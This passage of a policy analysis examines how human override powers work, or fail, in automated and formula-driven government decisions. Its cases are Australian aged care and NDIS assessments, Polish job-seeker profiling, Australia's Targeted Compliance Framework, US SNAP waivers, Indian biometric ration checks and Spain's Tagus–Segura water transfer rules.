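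The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT, long waits, co-payments and higher prices among several settings that too often accelerate older people's decline. If all of these do harm at once, it is hard to tell from outcomes alone how much of the harm comes from the algorithm.

The evidence about the override is much stronger than the evidence about the algorithm. Legally, an assessor who knows that an ongoing level is wrong cannot replace it. This is clear from the department's own papers, and the Ombudsman agrees. The number of people affected is unknown.

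### Consistency and limited money

In its defence, the department argues that people with similar characteristics and functional needs should receive the same funding, which they won't if the level depends on who visits them. It also argues that aged care money is limited, so a standard method is the fair way to share it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments of 2023 and the more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

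The consistency argument against overrides has merit. More than 100,000 people are in the queue, so a generous assessor who raises one client's level leaves less for the others, and families who know how to argue would probably benefit most from an override.

But the algorithm uses only the answers to its questions, so two women who give the same answers get the same level even if one has a condition that the questions miss. When asked whether the algorithm would take hardship or other extenuating circumstances into account, the department listed the three layers, none of which measures hardship.

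The argument that money is limited is weaker for the program's first year. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament from the Centre Alliance party, said in Question Time that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year, and cited industry figures that providers could have served another 30,000 people. According to the HeadTopics summary, the Aged Care Minister, Sam Rae, replied that providers lacked capacity. If he was right, workers and services ran short before money did. The argument still has some force because a higher level also commits the budget for later years.

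### Attempts to restore a human decision

In June 2026, Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill (HelloCare, *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule*, 2026). It would let assessors vary the tool's result when their clinical judgement indicates it is wrong. HelloCare (2026) reported later that month that notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and that people assessed since November 2025 could seek a new assessment.

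The trigger is the assessor's own judgement, and the assessor, who holds the override power, is already present. Both factors of availability defined earlier would therefore be close to one, at least for assessors confident enough to use the power.

The government had announced a three-month review of the IAT that month, but the review did not cover human oversight. The Senate then passed Ruston's bill over Labor's opposition. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae now promised his own mechanism for human oversight, to follow consultation over the winter.

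The bill also had to pass the House of Representatives, and a campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking it there. The petition is partisan, but its claim is consistent with the Ombudsman still describing a law without an override in late October.

Rae's mechanism came in stages. Under a procedure announced in July, assessors can refer to the department any results they think are wrong. Anderson doubted that this was enough. On 16 October, ten days before his report came out, the government announced a process for reviewing results in exceptional circumstances, and it expects to open this process in January 2027. The department noted Anderson's recommendation for a power of substitution and pointed to this narrower process for complex cases.

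The two proposals differ in both the holder and the trigger:

| | Ombudsman's recommendation | Government's route |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the result | The assessment delegate | The department, after escalation |
| Condition | Result clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | Exceptional circumstances |
| Status | Needs legislation | Expected to begin in January 2027 |

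Who gets an override will depend mostly on the word "exceptional". The word suits a person whose situation is so rare that no questionnaire could have anticipated it, but the more often the algorithm makes a particular mistake, the harder it is to describe that mistake as an exception. Suppose the algorithm underrates diseases that worsen quickly, and 1,000 people get too low a level for that reason. Each case looks like the other 999, and a careful official might find nothing exceptional in any of them. If 50 of the 1,000 also have some unusual feature that qualifies them, the trigger factor is 1 in 20, however fast the department answers.

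The government could avoid this by defining exceptional circumstances to include any clinically inappropriate result, although "exceptional" would then mean very little. It would also need to give the department a lawful way to depart from section 81-10, because otherwise an official could agree that a result was wrong and still have to approve it.

Escalating a case also adds a step to a process that was already slow. Before the new program started, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. If delegates could substitute a result, they would do so before the person joined the next queue.

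The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee reached the same view as the Ombudsman on this point. Its interim report on the program made 19 recommendations, including a change to the law so that a human can intervene at the point of assessment. Labor's senators reserved their comments for the final report. The committee's *Support at Home Program* page dates the inquiry to November 2025. The final report was due on 24 November 2026, but the committee extended the inquiry to November 2027.

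A separate independent review will examine how the algorithms set levels and priorities, and the government has promised to publish it in the first half of 2027. It could show what share of results are clinically wrong. The exceptional-circumstances route is due to open before that share is known, so the department will have to set the route's capacity without knowing how many cases need it.

### A chief executive who cannot delegate

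The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disability, is moving towards a similar arrangement. Under a model the government announced in September 2025, staff will interview participants using an assessment tool called I-CAN, which will generate their budgets. Brennan and colleagues, citing press reports, say that staff will no longer have discretion to amend a participant's plan and can only request a new assessment with different inputs. The agency that runs the scheme has said that I-CAN is not an automated system because trained people conduct the assessments. The institute replies that human involvement makes a system less automated only if the person has real power over the outcome, and the aged care case supports this view.

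The scope for review may also narrow. As the institute understands the proposed rules, the assessment would be an input to the decision to approve a plan and would not be reviewable on its own. A tribunal that thought the budget was wrong could order another assessment but could not change the plan directly. The department now expects the new planning system to begin on 1 April 2027.

A separate bill, the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026, deals with automation across the scheme. It is the third in a series of changes, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). As introduced, its section 59B(4) would let the agency's chief executive arrange for computer programs to take actions that involve a discretion, an evaluative judgement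 or a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues know of no other Australian law that expressly goes so far. They call for a general law on automated decisions and want this bill amended to bar computers, as a general rule, from taking actions that need discretion or judgement.

The government describes a more modest purpose. *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) gives processing claims and payments as examples. These examples show how the agency intends to use the power, while the other account describes how far the power extends, so the two are compatible. The bill would also let the minister add any other provision of the Act to the list that a computer may apply. To add a provision that calls for judgement, the minister would only need to be satisfied that doing so is appropriate.

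Under the override in section 59B(7), the chief executive may substitute a different action when satisfied that the computer's action is not the "correct or preferable" one. This wording is close to what the Office of Parliamentary Counsel now recommends. An aged care assessor would find it useful because the test depends on the result.

Section 202(2A) forbids the chief executive to delegate the power. Brennan and colleagues note that the Act would expressly bar delegation of no other chief executive power, and they find no clear reason for this in the explanatory memorandum. They predict backlogs, with only a small share of wrong decisions reaching the chief executive. The bill also contains no duty to consider requests.

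Aged care gives a rough idea of the load. The 834 review requests arrived at about 40 a month if the count goes back to July 2024, when the IAT came into use, or about 167 a month if it starts with the new program in November 2025. At an hour each, the lower rate would take up a week of the chief executive's month and the higher rate all of it. The disability scheme could easily produce more requests, because processing claims involves far more individual actions than classifying people does.

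Staff could ease the bottleneck by investigating each request and putting a recommendation on one page. At five minutes a page, the chief executive could decide 167 requests in about 14 hours, although staff would in effect be deciding most of them. Resubmitting claims might also remove many small errors.

A bigger uncertainty is whether people could avoid the substitution power by asking for an ordinary internal review. Under section 59B(11), the power does not limit other provisions for review. Brennan and colleagues fear that it would limit them anyway, because only the chief executive may substitute a decision and section 100(5A) of the Act prevents the chief executive from reviewing his or her own decisions. This reading is possible but not compelling, since an officer conducting a review under section 100 could arguably rely on that section instead of the substitution power. Brennan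 and colleagues themselves ask for clarification.

The prediction therefore holds for the clause considered alone, because one person cannot personally consider as many requests as a large program generates. Whether participants would face the delays depends on how much the agency automates and how much ordinary review remains, which nobody can observe until the agency uses the powers.

After the institute wrote, the House amended the bill on 1 July 2026 to require the chief executive to publish details about automated decisions. This may help outsiders spot errors, but it gives nobody else the power to fix them. The government moved further amendments in the Senate on 18 August. *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of these amendments, still describes the measure as a bill and lists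 no changes concerning automation or the substitution power.

Several of them do show that the government knows how to avoid a bottleneck. One lets qualified staff below the head of the scheme's regulator issue banning orders against unsafe providers, so that decisions come faster. Under another, if the agency has not decided a participant's request for a plan reassessment within 90 days, the request will count as refused and the participant can seek review. No such deadline would apply when a participant asks the chief executive to replace a computer's decision.

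## Do overrides and waivers work in unemployment and food benefits?

From 2014 to 2019, advisers in Poland's job centres could reject the category that software proposed for a job seeker without showing that the case was exceptional, but they hardly ever did. They kept this power throughout, whereas Australia's health department took the override away from aged care assessors.

### Polish job seekers in three profiles

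The category, called a profile, determined what help a person could apply for. People in profile I were close to finding work and could use job placement and a few other services. People in profile II could apply for most services, such as skills training and subsidised jobs, but could lose all their entitlements if they didn't cooperate. People in profile III didn't have to look for work, but they couldn't use the regular programmes, and the alternatives hardly existed in practice. In January 2018, the researcher Jedrzej Niklas reported for HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, that 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. About a third therefore had little prospect of help unless somebody changed their profile.

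The ministry kept the formula secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won access to it in court. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) uses the material released to Panoptykon and other ministry papers to compare the formula with the law behind it. The software used the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and education, were already on file, and the adviser entered the other 16 during an interview. Each answer or combination of answers scored from 0 to 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The software added up the points on two scales, distance from the labour market and readiness to enter it, then multiplied each total by a coefficient and compared the result with fixed cut-offs.

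The law left much more room for judgement. The statute required help that suited the person's needs, and a ministerial regulation listed 15 factors without weighting them. The ministry, however, had set the coefficients to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It later changed these targets to 70% and 15%. The statute therefore supported an adviser who thought a client needed something different.

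AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which advisers overrode the software in just under 1% of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur cite earlier research that found corrections in fewer than 4%. The two figures may cover different periods. The ministry estimated that its 2015 adjustments to the formula would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, so one recalibration could change more profiles than all the advisers' overrides.

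Like the EDPS, AlgorithmWatch blames lack of time and fear of scrutiny. The procedure made both worse because advisers had to give a reason only when they disagreed with the software. If a written reason takes ten minutes, an adviser who sees 20 people a day and corrects five of the results spends 50 minutes on reasons. Accepting all 20 results takes no extra time and leaves no record that a supervisor could question.

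A low rate may have less worrying explanations. Most of the profiles may have been right, although in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, which is hard to reconcile with staff agreeing with it more than 96% of the time. A better profile may also often not have been worth the trouble, because moving someone from profile III to profile II let them apply for a programme but didn't create a place on one. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13 in 100 registered unemployed people received any of the active programmes, such as training.

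The rate also misses some disagreement. Some advisers changed the answers they entered until the software gave the profile they wanted, and the statistics would count those cases as agreement. In some offices the computer's result was in effect final, while in others it was one part of a wider discussion with the client.

Job seekers could do little to make an adviser reconsider. According to AlgorithmWatch, the profiling law gave them no right to know how the system reached its result or to demand human intervention. Many complained under general administrative law instead. Niklas also found that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. He may have meant changes after the first interview, since the adviser could refuse the software's proposal during that interview.

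The Supreme Audit Office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner then challenged profiling in the Constitutional Tribunal on the narrower ground that the ministry had listed the personal data it could use in a regulation, when the constitution required parliament to do so in a statute. The tribunal agreed in 2018, and the government abolished profiling the following year. The override played little part in that outcome.

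### A discretion that the software left out

Polish advisers could at least record a different decision. Australian officials handling penalties for job seekers gained wide discretion in April 2022, but their software kept cancelling payments under the old rules.

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, penalises people on unemployment benefits who fail to meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Failures earn demerits. Someone with five demerits enters a penalty zone if an official judges that they can meet their requirements. In that zone, a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's benefit and a second costs two weeks'. After a third, the benefit stops, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and officials at another agency,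 Services Australia, decide the penalties.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces the problem to a change to one word in section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. The section used to provide that the Secretary "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment if they had persistently failed to meet obligations and had no reasonable excuse. On 8 April 2022, "must" became "may", so an official who found no reasonable excuse also had to consider whether a penalty was the right response. The government's explanatory material gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

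On paper, this override was readily available, because its only condition was the failure itself and the official who held the power already had the file open. But the software cancelled the payment as soon as the official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. Nobody considered the second question, so the response factor was zero. An official who wanted to spare someone could only do so by finding that the person had a reasonable excuse.

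Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, this process produced 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people.

It happened because the people who changed the law did not expect the amendment to change anything in practice. DEWR told the Ombudsman the amendment was supposed to reflect existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. On 23 April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on the bill as "critically important". The two agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that it expected no changes to policy or process, and the Ombudsman found no further questions from Services Australia.

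Quality checks didn't catch the mistake either. DEWR tested whether its software followed the department's business rules, but could not show the Ombudsman that it had tested those rules against the Act. Services Australia checked for decisions without a legal basis, but assumed the automated cancellations had one.

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate matter noticed the problem. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused these cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the lawyers' warning, without a public announcement. The pause was an override, and it shows that the Secretary could act when individual officials could not. The Ombudsman thought the March draft had made the risk certain enough for DEWR to act, and criticised the department for leaving job seekers to bear that risk in the meantime.

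Although the decisions were unlawful, some of the 964 people might have lost their benefit even if an official had considered their circumstances. When DEWR reviewed the cases, it recommended immediate compensation in 651, or about two-thirds. That share is a poor estimate of how often an official would have used the discretion, because DEWR was deciding on compensation, years later and from old files. It does suggest that considering people's circumstances would have changed the outcome in more than a few cases.

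By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received $872,964 in compensation, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The average of about $1,445 is close to four weeks of benefit at 2025 rates, so it probably covered little more than the lost payments. A person who lost a tenancy because of the cancellation would need more. The Ombudsman found the process unfair because people who wanted to claim more had to find old records to show how the government's mistake had affected them. DEWR did not offer compensation to roughly 300 people, 54 of whom sent further information for a second review.

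The people affected were also among those least able to pursue such a claim. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty reading.

As a further safeguard, the 2022 Act required the Secretary to establish a digital protections framework covering matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias, but it set no deadline. DEWR drafted the framework but deferred it to align it with wider government work on automated decisions, and more than three years later it was still not in place. In August 2025 the Ombudsman recommended, among other things, that DEWR establish the framework and keep the section 42AF(2) cancellations paused until it could ensure they were lawful. DEWR accepted all the recommendations.

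The software's problems went well beyond one missing step. In June 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte reported that the system had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the legislation. DEWR meanwhile paused several other kinds of penalty. The Point (2026) reported that the government had announced $44 million to fix the framework, most of it for human decision-makers. Garbutt-Young reported in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* that the IT system then went offline for several months for a major upgrade.

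DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, from August 2026, set out a return in stages. On 26 October 2026, DEWR restarted the paused powers to cancel payments to people who have not met a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks and to suspend payments to people who refuse work. The penalties for persistent failures, where the software had left out the discretion, should return in early 2027.

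In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) objects that DEWR has not answered its questions about fairness or shown that it can handle the extra calls. The group counts more than 80,000 cancellations under the returning rules in one year before the pause. If that is right, the power already restored affects far more people than the one that caused the scandal. The Polish advisers' experience suggests that giving officials time to think about each case will matter more than giving them a box on the screen for their decision.

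### Food benefits where jobs are scarce

SNAP, the American food assistance programme, gives adults who are considered able to work and have no dependants only three months of benefits in any three years, unless they meet a work requirement. Officials must apply this written rule whatever software they use. The override is a waiver that suspends the time limit for everyone in an area.

A state must request a waiver, and the federal Secretary of Agriculture may then grant it if the area meets the test. A resident who can't find work has no part in the procedure.

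Until 2025, an area could qualify for a waiver if its unemployment rate was over 10% or if it had too few jobs for the people living there. The second ground was a matter of judgment, so a state could argue for it with local evidence. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, removed that ground. Outside Alaska and Hawaii, only the 10% threshold remains.

USDA, the federal agriculture department, tells states in one document that a rate of exactly 10% is enough, but elsewhere it requires a rate over 10%. When USDA answered a request from Alaska, it quoted the law's wording as "over 10 percent".

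That threshold is very high. Monthly unemployment in the United States peaked at 10.0% after the 2008 financial crisis, and an area with that rate would not qualify. The measure also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. A mill town with 1,000 people in the labour force, 120 of them unemployed, has a rate of 12%. If 40 of the unemployed stop looking, the official rate falls to 80 out of 960, or 8.3%, and the town no longer qualifies, even though it has no more jobs than before. Averaging the rate over many months would also delay a waiver after a sudden closure.

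Areas of Alaska and Hawaii can also qualify with an unemployment rate 1.5 times the national one. If the national rate is 4%, an area of Alaska needs 6%, while an area of Ohio needs more than 10%. USDA describes this option as permanent, but Ballotpedia (2026) and the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) report that the special rules run only through 2028. That end date may instead apply to a separate exemption the Act created for individuals in the two states.

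Waivers were common before the change. In the third quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, three states had statewide waivers and 25 had waivers for particular counties, according to Ballotpedia's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program work requirements*. Supporters of the stricter test can fairly ask why more than half the states needed a waiver when national unemployment was only a little over 4%. The count alone doesn't show whether waivers were overused, since a state with one waived county counts the same as a state with 50. But a test as open as "too few jobs" does let a state that dislikes the time limit avoid it, which is the false opening described earlier.

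The waivers in force make it harder to establish how many areas now pass the 10% test, because many were granted under an older test that has since been repealed. USDA tried to end some waivers early, all of them granted under the old test. FRAC (2025) expected the remaining ones, in about 20 states, to stop on 2 November 2025, although states had already planned their budgets around them. Litigation then led to a reversal, as Ballotpedia reported in April 2026. Waivers typically lasted one year, according to FRAC, so the reversal delayed their end but did not restore the old test.

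Areas in about 20 states lost waivers that had relied on the second ground, and would need unemployment above 10% to get new ones. FRAC, which campaigns against the time limit, concludes that the law "largely eliminates that safeguard". This seems right for most areas in normal times. Areas could still qualify for waivers in a severe recession, but places where unemployment stays at 7% or 8% for years would not.

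An area above the threshold can get a waiver only if its state requests one, and in its memo on the new test, USDA "strongly encourages" all states not to ask. A governor who agrees with the work requirement, or who wants to stay on good terms with the department, can choose not to apply.

The same Act introduced a work requirement for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, but set a gentler test for exceptions. States can ask for a hardship exception in counties where unemployment is at least 8% or 1.5 times the national rate, whichever is lower. With national unemployment at 4%, that threshold is 6%. A state could therefore excuse residents of a county with 7% unemployment from the work requirement for health insurance while the same people still faced the time limit on food benefits. It is hard to see why a shortage of jobs should excuse someone from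 one requirement and not the other. The Medicaid formula also works better in a national slump than a purely relative test would, because the threshold cannot rise above 8%.

### Fingerprints and grain in India

A SNAP waiver covers an area for months at a time, but someone who needs an exception in an Indian ration shop is already at the counter and can't wait for a ministry to decide.

India's ration shops supply subsidised grain to low-income households, which are entitled to five kilos per person a month. The eastern state of Jharkhand began to require customers to have their fingerprint checked by machine against Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. Normally, the shopkeeper can release the ration only if the fingerprint matches. The check can fail for ordinary reasons, such as skin worn by manual work, a bad connection or an Aadhaar number that was never linked to the ration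 card. A manual exception then allows the shopkeeper to hand over the grain after checking the customer's identity another way.

In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the reforms with large-scale randomised and natural experiments. For the randomised experiment, a lottery decided which sub-districts got the machines first, so the researchers could compare them with similar ones still waiting. The natural experiment came when the state began using the machines' sales records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left and reduced the next delivery accordingly.

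Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The machines alone did little to reduce theft, because a match proves that the customer came to the shop but not that she received her full ration. The savings came mainly from the smaller deliveries, which also hurt customers when a shopkeeper had already sold the missing grain illegally and had too little left for everyone.

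Counting everyone who lost access "at some point" doesn't distinguish occasional failures from persistent ones, which matters for judging how bad this was. If fingerprints fail at random for 3% of households each month, about 31% of households will miss at least one ration in a year, but few will miss many. If the same 3% fail every month, only 3% will miss any rations, but they will get nothing all year. The second pattern affects far fewer people but is much more dangerous.

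Scroll.in reported an older analysis by the economist Jean Drèze, which found that cardholders in Jharkhand's Ranchi district received 49% of their grain entitlement after the checks became compulsory. This fits the trial's finding of losses, but shopkeepers had been stealing grain for years, so the machines may not have caused the whole shortfall. Estimating their effect would require comparing the 49% with the share people received before the checks.

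Manual exceptions probably weren't easy to get, since so many entitled people went without benefits. However, the figures for lost benefits don't show how often a shopkeeper could have made an exception or refused to. Some of the losses also couldn't have been prevented by an exception, because a shopkeeper with no grain can't give any out.

Shopkeepers also had a reason to avoid making exceptions. When the state calculates deliveries from the machine's records, it counts any grain handed out without a record as still in stock and reduces the next delivery by that amount. A shopkeeper who serves ten families by hand at 25 kilos each could lose 250 kilos the following month unless the state accepts the entries in the paper register. The state has reason to distrust the register, though, because a dishonest shopkeeper can list customers who never came and sell their grain, which is the fraud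 that the fingerprints were meant to stop. The state therefore needs to require some proof for exceptions, but requiring too much would leave honest customers hungry.

An earlier trial by the same three researchers offers some evidence that the exception matters. Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric cards for paying pensions and wages on public works, but still allowed payments without a fingerprint match. Corruption fell there too, without a comparable loss of access. The programmes also differed in that one paid cash and the other handed out grain, so the manual payments can't explain the whole difference in access. In their later policy review, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar nevertheless listed building in safeguards first among five suggestions for biometric checks.

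Newer technology has not removed the need for an exception. The northern state of Himachal Pradesh brought in face recognition at ration shops because fingerprints did not always match and one-time codes sent by text failed to arrive. SFLC.in, a digital rights group, objects that people still have no alternative when the new check fails. Tyagi, writing about a national nutrition scheme, reports that face checks have also delayed food for pregnant women and new mothers in several states. The scheme identifies small children through a parent, usually the mother. In some cases in Bihar, Jharkhand and Karnataka, officials dropped a child from the rolls after the software failed to match the mother's face to an old photograph.

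### Which obstacles came from the threshold?

Only the SNAP waiver failed mainly because of its threshold. A looser threshold would not have helped in Poland or in the case of the Australian job seekers, because officials there already had the legal power to override.

| Case | Main obstacle | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Incentives: disagreement took time and invited blame | Procedure: only disagreement needed a written reason |
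| Targeted Compliance Framework | Software: it cancelled before anyone used the discretion | Procedure: tests did not compare the business rules with the Act |
| SNAP waivers | Threshold: unemployment above 10% | Procedure and incentives: a state must ask, and USDA discourages it |
| Indian ration shops | Procedure: a failed match needs another accepted proof | Incentives: an unrecorded sale can reduce the next delivery |

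The entry for India is the least certain, because the evidence that people lost rations is much stronger than the evidence about what shopkeepers did after a failed match. For Poland, the evidence is stronger on how rarely advisers intervened than on how often they should have.

The obstacles also differ in who can remove them. Congress would have to change the SNAP threshold. A Polish ministry could have required advisers to give a short reason for every profile, whether or not they agreed with the software, without a new law. In Australia, parliament had already changed the law, and the officials who ran the software needed to read the amended version.

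## When can officials depart from the rule in water allocation?

Spain has a conditional override clause for the Tagus–Segura transfer, a canal that takes water from the upper Tagus in central Spain to farms and towns in the dry south-east. Under the clause, a minister made the decision in 68 of the 142 months from October 2014 to July 2026. In most of the benefit cases, by contrast, officials either could not use the override or hardly ever did.

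In two American cases, officials could not depart from the rule quickly. At Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, water managers needed about six years to get permission to keep more winter water behind the dam. In January 2023, the operators of the big pumps in California's Delta had to cut pumping for 14 days during heavy storms and had no quick way to lift the cut.

### Storage levels on the Tagus

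Two reservoirs, Entrepeñas and Buendía, supply the Spanish canal. Under *Real Decreto 773/2014, de 12 de septiembre* (BOE, 2014), their combined storage at the start of each month determines which of four levels the system is in. The volumes below are in cubic hectometres (hm³), or millions of cubic metres.

| Level | Condition | Transfer per month | Who decides | Months, October 2014 to July 2026 |
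|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storage of at least 1,300, or inflow of at least 1,400 over 12 months | 60 | Commission | 10 |
| 2 | Storage below 1,300 but above the level 3 limit, and inflow below 1,400 | 27 | Commission | 53 |
| 3 | Storage no higher than a limit that varies from 586 in April to 688 in July | 0 to 20, with reasons | Minister | 68 |
| 4 | Storage below 400 | 0 | Nobody may approve a transfer | 11 |

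The month counts come from the lists of authorisations in *Informe de situación* (2026), a report by the Centro de Estudios Hidrográficos, a state research centre. The report gives the same volumes as the rule in force in August 2026, and the commission that supervises the canal applied those volumes again in October. Different volumes applied in some earlier months. Level 2, for instance, meant 38 hm³ a month until the government amended the decree in July 2021 (BOE, 2021).

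A formula sets the volume in levels 1 and 2, but the commission still authorises it. The Tagus basin authority supplies the measurements and the research centre does the calculation. Onda Cero's *La Comisión de Explotación del Tajo-Segura autoriza el trasvase* calls the level 2 authorisations automatic, which is fair because the decree gives the commission no choice about the monthly amount.

Under this rule, a small difference in storage can more than halve the transfer. On 1 August 2026, the reservoirs held 1,421.2 hm³, including 108.7 hm³ that the commission had authorised but not yet sent. The remaining 1,312.5 hm³ was just enough for level 1 and a transfer of 60 hm³. With 1% less, the system would have been in level 2 and the transfer would have been 27 hm³.

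The commission prefers to authorise six months at a time, so it also needs a forecast. The decree prescribes one:

Forecast inflow = a × (last month's inflow)^b

The values of a and b depend on the month. For August, a is 3.049 and b is 0.587, so the July 2026 inflow of 31.8 hm³ gives 23.2 hm³. The research centre added this to the storage and subtracted 51 hm³ for users on the Tagus, 60 hm³ for the transfer and 16 hm³ for evaporation. The result for 1 September was 1,208.7 hm³, which is level 2. The commission therefore authorised 60 hm³ for August and 27 hm³ for September at the same meeting, according to the environment ministry's *Trasvase Tajo-Segura* (MITECO, 2026).

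The formula is deliberately cautious and forecasts an inflow so low that only about one year in five would be drier. In wet weather, the forecast can be far too low. The formula gives a forecast of 48 hm³ for February 2026, based on January's inflow of 80.8 hm³, but the actual inflow was 377 hm³, the highest for any February since the canal opened. The error did little harm because the commission used measured storage again in March and raised the transfer to 60 hm³.

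### The minister's discretion

The decree calls level 3 an "exceptional hydrological situation", but level 3 applied in 48% of the months. A number defines the term and anyone can check the storage figure against it, so there is no doubt about what counts as "exceptional", as there is in Australian aged care.

An order of January 2020 explains that, in using this discretion, the minister starts from zero and must give reasons for any volume up to 20 hm³ (BOE, 2020). In practice, the minister approved the full 20 hm³ in 32 of the 68 months, nothing in one month and something in between in the other 35. The average was 15.9 hm³.

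The range limited what officials could decide from the start, and a guideline has since limited it further. In March 2019 the research centre presented a method that estimates how much water will be available for transfer over the next three months and sets each month's transfer at a third of that amount. With 45 hm³ available, for example, the monthly transfer is 15 hm³. If no more than 22.5 hm³ is available, the transfer is 7.5 hm³ a month, the minimum that the law reserves for towns, for as long as there is enough water.

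The minister approved the maximum in 23 of the 32 months before the guideline and in 9 of the 36 months after it. Lower reservoirs may explain part of the drop. The guideline doesn't bind the minister, who authorised nothing for September 2020 even though the reservoirs had been in level 2 the month before.

The decisions also came in time, in the sense that the minister made each one during the first month to which it applied. The 68 months needed 62 decisions, because three covered three months each, and the median date was the 17th. In August 2022, for example, the minister decided on the 5th and BOE (2022) published the order on the 9th. A farmer who has to plan irrigation on the 1st might find the 17th late, but the formula is not reliably faster, since the commission authorised the fixed volume for September 2025 on the last day of that month.

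The minister probably acts this quickly in large part because no new water goes south without an order, which gives farmers and towns good reason to complain. The formula has no result for level 3 that the minister could simply accept, as Polish job advisers accepted the computer's profiles. Also, nobody has to request the override or prove that their case qualifies.

Spain has also moved the power down the hierarchy. The cabinet used to make these decisions, including 32 between 1983 and 2009. Ministers have made them since December 2014, and in May 2021 the minister delegated the power to the secretary of state for the environment. By contrast, the Australian disability bill forbids its chief executive to delegate.

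The trigger factor is much harder to judge than the response factor. The minister can act in every level 3 month, but nobody has independently established in which months the fixed volumes gave a bad result. The available figures therefore show that the minister can use the power when storage is low, but they don't show that the power covers every case that needs it.

### A broken canal in level 2

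The rule does not cover a case that arose in October 2026. The canal had broken in two places in September, and repairs were due to last until mid-February 2027. On 1 October the reservoirs held 1,178.9 hm³, which is level 2. According to Europa Press' *El Tajo-Segura reabrirá de manera parcial el canal*, the commission authorised another 27 hm³ a month for October and November, to flow once the canal was working again. The commission authorised water for two months instead of six because of the repairs, so it had some discretion over the period but none over the amount.

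In Onda Cero's *Aprobado un nuevo trasvase bimensual de 54 hectómetros cúbicos*, Borja Castro, head of an association of towns around the reservoirs, criticised the automatic approval. The regional government of Castilla-La Mancha, where the reservoirs lie, was surprised that approvals continued while the canal was shut.

The region also argued that the rules forbid sending water more than three months after its authorisation, so existing authorisations would soon lapse (El Español, *El Gobierno reabrirá el trasvase parcialmente pese a las roturas*, 2026). About 98 hm³ had not yet been sent, and the deadline was the end of the year. Mercedes Gómez, the regional minister responsible, said that only a drought emergency could justify sending water left over from the previous hydrological year, which ended on 30 September.

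If she is right, this is a second conditional override clause, and a broken canal doesn't meet its condition. The national government responded by suspending repairs on the first stretch and reopening part of the canal until 31 December. It says the water sent by then will count towards the new year. Castilla-La Mancha has threatened to sue if water moves after the deadline.

Gómez also objected more broadly that the canal had carried almost 600 hm³ in the previous year, against a usual 350, so the south-east now had more water than the Tagus. Her figure for the canal is plausible, since about 467 hm³ had reached the south-east by 1 August, according to the research centre. But the formula depends only on water in the upper Tagus, so a full reservoir at the other end of the canal cannot reduce the transfer or give the minister discretion over it.

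### Courts and the pending reform

At level 3, the decree doesn't dictate the volume, but the minister must give reasons for the one chosen, which allows a court to examine how the discretion was used. At levels 1 and 2, a court can check little except the arithmetic. The Audiencia Nacional (2021), Spain's National High Court, ruled on a level 3 order from August 2018. The reservoirs had held 652.2 hm³ on the first of that month, against a limit of 661. The court described the minister's power as both discretionary and reasoned.

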